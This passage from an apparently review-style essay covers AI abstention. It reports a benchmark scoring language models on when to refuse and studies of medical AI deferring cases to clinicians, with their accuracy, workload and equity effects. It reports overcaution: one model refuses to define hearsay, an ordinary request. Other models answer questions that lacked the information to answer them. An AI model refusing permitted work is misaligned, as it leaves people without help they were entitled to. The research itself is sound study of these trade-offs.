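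As a check on the AI judges, 25 master's and doctoral students made the same kind of comparisons for 1,500 questions. The rank correlation between the human and AI orderings was 0.71, where 1 means identical. This is decent agreement about which errors are worse, but the threshold depends on how much worse they are, which a rank correlation doesn't measure. Some individual costs are debatable. A wrong definition of hearsay has a cost of 4.77, slightly more than the 4.41 for naming one of two women as a prostitute with no evidence. The costs reflect harm to the person relying on the answer and may leave out harm to the person it describes.

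Lei and colleagues tested 20 models. Their main measure, UtilityAUC, averages a model's score over different limits on how many of its responses the system may use. It is scaled so that 0 is the worst possible result and 1 is the best.

| Model | Correct on answerable questions | Proper refusals | UtilityAUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 75.0% | 62.4% | 0.730 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 71.9% | 86.6% | 0.813 |
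| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 61.7% | 91.9% | 0.823 |
| GPT-5 | 60.8% | 79.6% | 0.735 |

GPT-5.6 Sol was the most accurate of the 20 models on answerable questions, but it scored below GPT-5, which got far fewer right, because GPT-5.6 Sol more often answered when it should have refused. Asked for the best treatment for a woman with hand tremors, it named a drug, although the question gave no diagnosis. Gemini 3.6 Flash declined to answer that question, but it also declined to define hearsay, which GPT-5.6 Sol defined correctly.

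More reasoning raised accuracy on answerable questions in all four models tested, but it also made them answer more of the questions they should have refused. The overall score rose for one model, fell for another and barely changed for the other two.

These rankings depend on the mix of questions in the benchmark and on C_R. Half of the questions call for a refusal, which strongly favors cautious models. The order of the models is similar for C_R between 0.5 and 4 but changes substantially at 16 and above, where refusals are heavily penalized and GPT-5.6 Sol does better relative to the other models.

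The models were never told any of the costs. In the main test, the prompt was to answer only if the information was sufficient and the model was confident. UtilityBench therefore measures how well a model's default caution fits the stakes, not whether the model acts on a stated cost.

A further test prompted four models to consider the consequences of an error before answering. All four did better than with no instruction, although one gained very little. Three did worse than when simply told to answer only when confident. When the stakes are unclear, asking a clarifying question might work better than either instruction, but the benchmark counts such questions as refusals, so a model loses 2 points for asking one about an answerable question.

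## Deferral to humans in deployed systems

In a clinic, the value of abstaining depends on how well the person who takes over decides the case. Most of the evidence comes from medicine, where researchers have tested systems on old records, run a large randomised trial and followed systems in daily use. None of the systems they studied represented uncertainty about how bad a missed disease or a false alarm is.

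### Learning from old records when to defer

CoDoC (Complementarity-Driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow) is a small program added to an existing diagnostic AI. For each case, it either uses the AI's answer or passes the case to clinicians. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) described it in a preprint, and *Nature Medicine* published the final version in 2023. CoDoC needs only the AI's confidence score, not the X-ray, and it doesn't change the diagnostic AI, so it works with commercial products that a hospital can't modify.

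CoDoC uses past cases for which it has the AI's score, the clinicians' decision, and the truth, for example from a biopsy. It estimates how often the AI and the clinicians were right at each score, and defers to the clinicians at scores where they did better. For example, if the clinicians were right on 90% of old cases with scores near 0.4 and the AI was right on 80%, CoDoC would defer a new case with that score. Few past cases share the same score, and very few of those are cancers, so CoDoC smooths its estimates across neighbouring scores. Smoothing made almost no difference with large datasets, but with little data CoDoC beat an unsmoothed search for the best thresholds.

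At some scores, the clinicians may miss less disease while the AI raises fewer false alarms. CoDoC therefore needs a weight, λ, to trade sensitivity (the share of people with the disease that it flags) against specificity (the share of people without the disease that it clears). The researchers choose λ, which is a fixed input to CoDoC. In the UK test data, 414 of 25,856 women had breast cancer, so giving sensitivity and specificity equal weight means counting a missed cancer as about 61 times as bad as a false alarm.

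The table compares CoDoC with clinicians and with the AI alone on three of the datasets. Each pair of figures gives sensitivity, then specificity.

| Data | Clinicians | AI alone | CoDoC | Human readings per case, without and with CoDoC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK mammograms | 67.6%, 96.1% | 64.9%, 93.9% | 68.3%, 96.9% | 2.1, 0.7 |
| US mammograms | 96.7%, 84.5% | 86.7%, 70.0% | 96.7%, 90.9% | 1, 0.47 |
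| Chest X-rays for tuberculosis, Bangladesh (one of five AI products) | 89.4%, 62.4% | 89.7%, 62.7% | 89.2%, 67.7% | 1, 0.26 |

The UK comparison is the most demanding, because two radiologists read each mammogram there and a third may settle disagreements. The abstract reports 25% fewer false positives and 66% less work for clinicians, but the specificities in the table imply that false positives fell by only about a fifth. The US sensitivities are based on only about 30 cancers.

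CoDoC improved three of the five tuberculosis products but not the two most accurate ones. To test whether a better rule could have helped, Dvijotham and colleagues let CoDoC defer in up to ten ranges of scores and tuned it on the test data itself. Even with this unfair advantage, it gained almost nothing. Deferral helps only if the score can identify cases where people do better than the machine.

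These results come from a simulation of what Google DeepMind (2023) called a "hypothetical medical setting". The clinicians had made their decisions earlier, without knowing that an AI would defer to them.

### The MASAI trial

MASAI, a Swedish breast-screening trial, tested a different way of dividing work between AI and radiologists, using real patients. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to standard double reading, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023) describe the procedure in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*. In the AI group, a commercial program called Transpara scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The radiologists could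 see the score, and the program marked suspicious areas on mammograms that scored 8 or more.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports the cancers found and the workload. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) adds the trial's main outcome, interval cancers, which are cancers that screening misses and that are found before the next round or within two years of the last one.

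| | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found by screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

AI-supported screening found 29% more cancers per woman screened, with 44% fewer readings and almost the same rate of false positives. The difference in interval cancers could be due to chance. The trial met its goal of showing that AI support would not increase interval cancers by more than 20%.

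In the MASAI trial, at least one radiologist read every mammogram, and the program chose only whether a second would. It never decided a case itself, so it had no decisions to defer. It sent the second reader the cases with the highest risk, whereas a classifier that defers sends people the cases it is unsure how to decide. The two groups overlap because cancer is rare enough that even the riskiest mammograms can be close decisions. Among the first 80,000 women in the trial, 7% of those in the AI group with a score of 10 turned out to have cancer. At that probability, a recall is worthwhile if a missed cancer is at least 13 times as bad as an unnecessary recall.

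The trial tested the triage together with the marks and scores on the radiologists' screens, so it can't show how much each contributed to the benefit. Lång and colleagues expected the scores to make radiologists more willing to recall high-risk women and less willing to recall low-risk ones. That makes sense even if the costs of errors stay the same.

### Leaving difficult mammograms unclassified

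The software in a German study comes closer to abstaining. It tags mammograms as normal when it is confident, warns radiologists if they clear one that it rates highly suspicious, and gives no prediction for the rest. *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* (Leibig et al., 2022) had tested this approach on old records, using separate confidence thresholds for normal and suspicious cases.

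Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, followed 461,818 women at 12 German screening sites. The software tagged 57% of mammograms as normal, found 1.5% highly suspicious and left about 42% unclassified. Radiologists who used it found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and recalled slightly fewer women. These figures are adjusted estimates, because the radiologists chose when to use the software and used it more often on mammograms it had tagged as normal. As in MASAI, people still read every mammogram.

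### What people do with deferred cases

In two experiments, people decided deferred cases differently than they would have without any AI. Simulations of deferral usually assume that there is no difference.

Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, showed 198 people 80 photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti and asked whether each contained an animal. A model had deferred on all 80. Participants were right 58.4% of the time when they saw only the photograph, and 61.9% when a message added that the model had deferred. Bondi and colleagues suggest the message made them concentrate harder. Showing the model's uncertain prediction hurt accuracy. On photographs the model had got wrong, participants who saw its prediction without the deferral message were right 41.9% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

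The message had a less welcome effect in medicine. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) gave 259 clinicians written cases of hospital patients with acute respiratory failure and asked how they would treat them. Each patient could have any combination of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease, and each condition has its own treatment. One group saw all of an AI's predictions. The other group saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of the wrong predictions and a few correct ones. The table covers only the conditions for which the researchers judged the prediction potentially harmful.

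| | Correct treatment decisions | Patients treated unnecessarily, of those who didn't need it | Patients left untreated, of those who needed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 40% | 31% |
| AI prediction shown | 50% | 55% | 41% |
| AI abstains | 55% | 41% | 42% |

Hiding the bad predictions eliminated the extra unnecessary treatments but did not reduce the extra missed treatments. Jabbour and colleagues note that missing a needed treatment may harm these patients more than giving an unnecessary one. If it harms them much more, abstaining protected them very little, although overall accuracy improved.

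Some clinicians may have read the message as a sign that the condition was absent, even though they had to confirm beforehand that it didn't mean this. The AI still showed its other predictions for the same patient, which may also have drawn attention away from the condition it left out. Missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used a decision-support tool and by 2 points among those who had, but the study was too small to test that difference. Every clinician also did the cases without AI first, so tiredness may explain part of the change from the first row. It can't explain the difference between the other two rows, because the researchers randomly assigned clinicians to those groups.

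### Hard cases and too many cases

Cases that are hard for a model tend to be hard for people too. In the Serengeti experiment, participants who didn't see the model's prediction were right on 66.3% of the photographs the model had classified correctly, but on only 50.5% of those it had got wrong. Individual volunteers who had labelled the full collection were about 96% accurate. A designer who assumed 96% accuracy on deferred photographs would greatly overestimate the benefit of deferring.

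Deferral can still help when people find the cases hard. In *Collaborative strategies for deploying artificial intelligence to complement physician diagnoses*, Farzaneh, Ansari and colleagues (2023) examined chest X-rays for signs of acute respiratory distress syndrome, a severe lung condition. Physicians alone were 80.8% accurate and the AI alone was 84.7% accurate. When the AI went first and deferred when unsure, accuracy was 86.9%. The AI could decide up to 79% of cases, which left the physicians with the most difficult ones. This was another simulation, so it doesn't show how physicians would perform after a whole day of such cases.

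Difficult cases also take longer, so a count of avoided readings overstates the time saved. In the German study, radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on a mammogram tagged as normal and 67 seconds on any other. Skipping all those tagged as normal, which were 59% of the mammograms in the AI group, would have saved only about 46% of their reading time. MASAI didn't measure reading time.

None of these experiments tested what happens when deferred cases arrive faster than people can handle them. Designers can prevent this by capping deferrals. Bondi and colleagues set the cap at about 1% of images, which would leave people about 1,000 a month to check instead of 109,000. The percentage can be much higher in deployed eye screening. The review *Barriers and Enablers Influencing the Implementation of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that between 3% and 24% of images were too poor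 to grade in several studies of AI screening for diabetic eye disease. In another study, the AI rejected 36% of images and an ophthalmologist rejected 16%. The AI also found more disease that needed a specialist, and referrals rose by 72%.

### Who gets no answer

A system may abstain more often for some groups than for others. IDx-DR, which also detects diabetic eye disease, was the first diagnostic AI that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised to work without a clinician's review. It gives no result if the photographs are too poor. In Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues' *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (2018), it gave no result for 33 of 852 patients, 10 of whom had the disease. It caught 173 (87%) of the 198 diseased patients for whom it did give a result. Abstaining is safe only if someone examines the remaining patients. If clinics had sent all 33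 home, the system would have caught 173 of 208 diseased patients, or 83%, below the trial's target of 85%.

The trial report also lists the characteristics of all 73 patients whom the researchers couldn't include in the accuracy figures: the 33 with poor photographs and 40 without an expert grading for comparison.

| Group | Share excluded |
|---|---|
| Black patients | 13% |
| White patients | 6% |
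| Aged 65 or over | 12% |
| Under 65 | 6% |
| Clouded lens, or lens that could not be graded | 29% |
| Other patients | 5% |

Abràmoff and colleagues report no significant difference by race overall. But a direct comparison of Black patients with everyone else shows a gap that chance would produce only about once in 1,000 trials. More than half of the excluded patients lacked the expert grading, so how much of any gap came from the AI's abstentions can't be determined from these figures.

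Image quality also differs between patient groups in other eye-imaging data. *Retinograd-AI* (2025) presents a research tool for judging image quality in inherited eye diseases. The tool rated 80% of images from White patients as usable, compared with 68% from Asian and mixed patients, and only 39% of images from children under 15. In *UK Biobank retinal imaging grading*, people with unusable images were older, poorer, more often non-White and more likely to have other illnesses. A system that abstains on poor images would therefore tend to leave out people who already have worse health.

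A difference in deferral rates between groups can also be a good sign. CoDoC deferred more often for women over 70, although it wasn't given anyone's age. The diagnostic AI raised many more false alarms than radiologists did for these women, and deferring removed most of the excess. MASAI did not record race or ethnicity, so it can't show whether its triage treated ethnic groups differently.

### Who decides how bad each error is

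In each of these systems, people set the balance between missed cases and false alarms, either in advance or case by case.

| System | Who set the balance, and how |
|---|---|
| CoDoC | Researchers chose λ and based the AI's threshold on clinicians' past sensitivity and specificity |
| MASAI | Researchers set the cut-off for a second reading, and radiologists decided whom to recall |
| German screening software | Radiologists decided whom to recall |
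| IDx-DR | The trial required at least 85% sensitivity and 82.5% specificity, after discussion with the FDA |
| Serengeti cameras | Researchers gave sensitivity and specificity equal weight |

A statistical margin can imply how much expert time must be saved to justify one more error. Lång and colleagues say they chose MASAI's 20% limit by weighing interval cancers against radiologists' workload. At the rates the trial later found, that limit would allow one extra interval cancer for about every 2,600 readings saved. A radiologist reading 50 mammograms an hour, the speed they assume, would take 52 hours to do those readings. The trial did much better than the limit, which defined what would have counted as success.

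Whether AI support did better in MASAI hardly depends on how missed cancers are weighed against false alarms, because it found more cancers without a clear increase in false alarms. But some of the extra cancers were in situ, meaning they had not spread into surrounding tissue (68 with AI support, against 45 with standard reading). Some in situ cancers would never cause harm, so treating them can also be an error. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the lowest grade, which is the most likely to be harmless. A cost matrix with only "cancer" and "no cancer" can't represent the difference between harmful and harmless cancers.

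These studies of breast screening, tuberculosis, eye disease, respiratory failure and wildlife photographs can show whether a way of dividing cases between people and software finds more disease or saves work. None of the systems asked about costs or otherwise tried to learn how bad an error is, so the studies can't show whether software can learn this. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026) examines medical language models that can ask questions, but only about the patient's condition. This evidence covers few fields, and a bank could detect fraud with a system that asks about costs and publish nothing about it.

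In the German data, radiologists using the software recalled 1,905 women whose mammograms it had tagged as normal, and 20 of them had cancer. If the software had cleared those mammograms by itself, it would have spared 94 women a false alarm for every cancer missed, and saved a great deal of reading time. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much worse a missed cancer is than a false alarm, so a cost query would be useful here.
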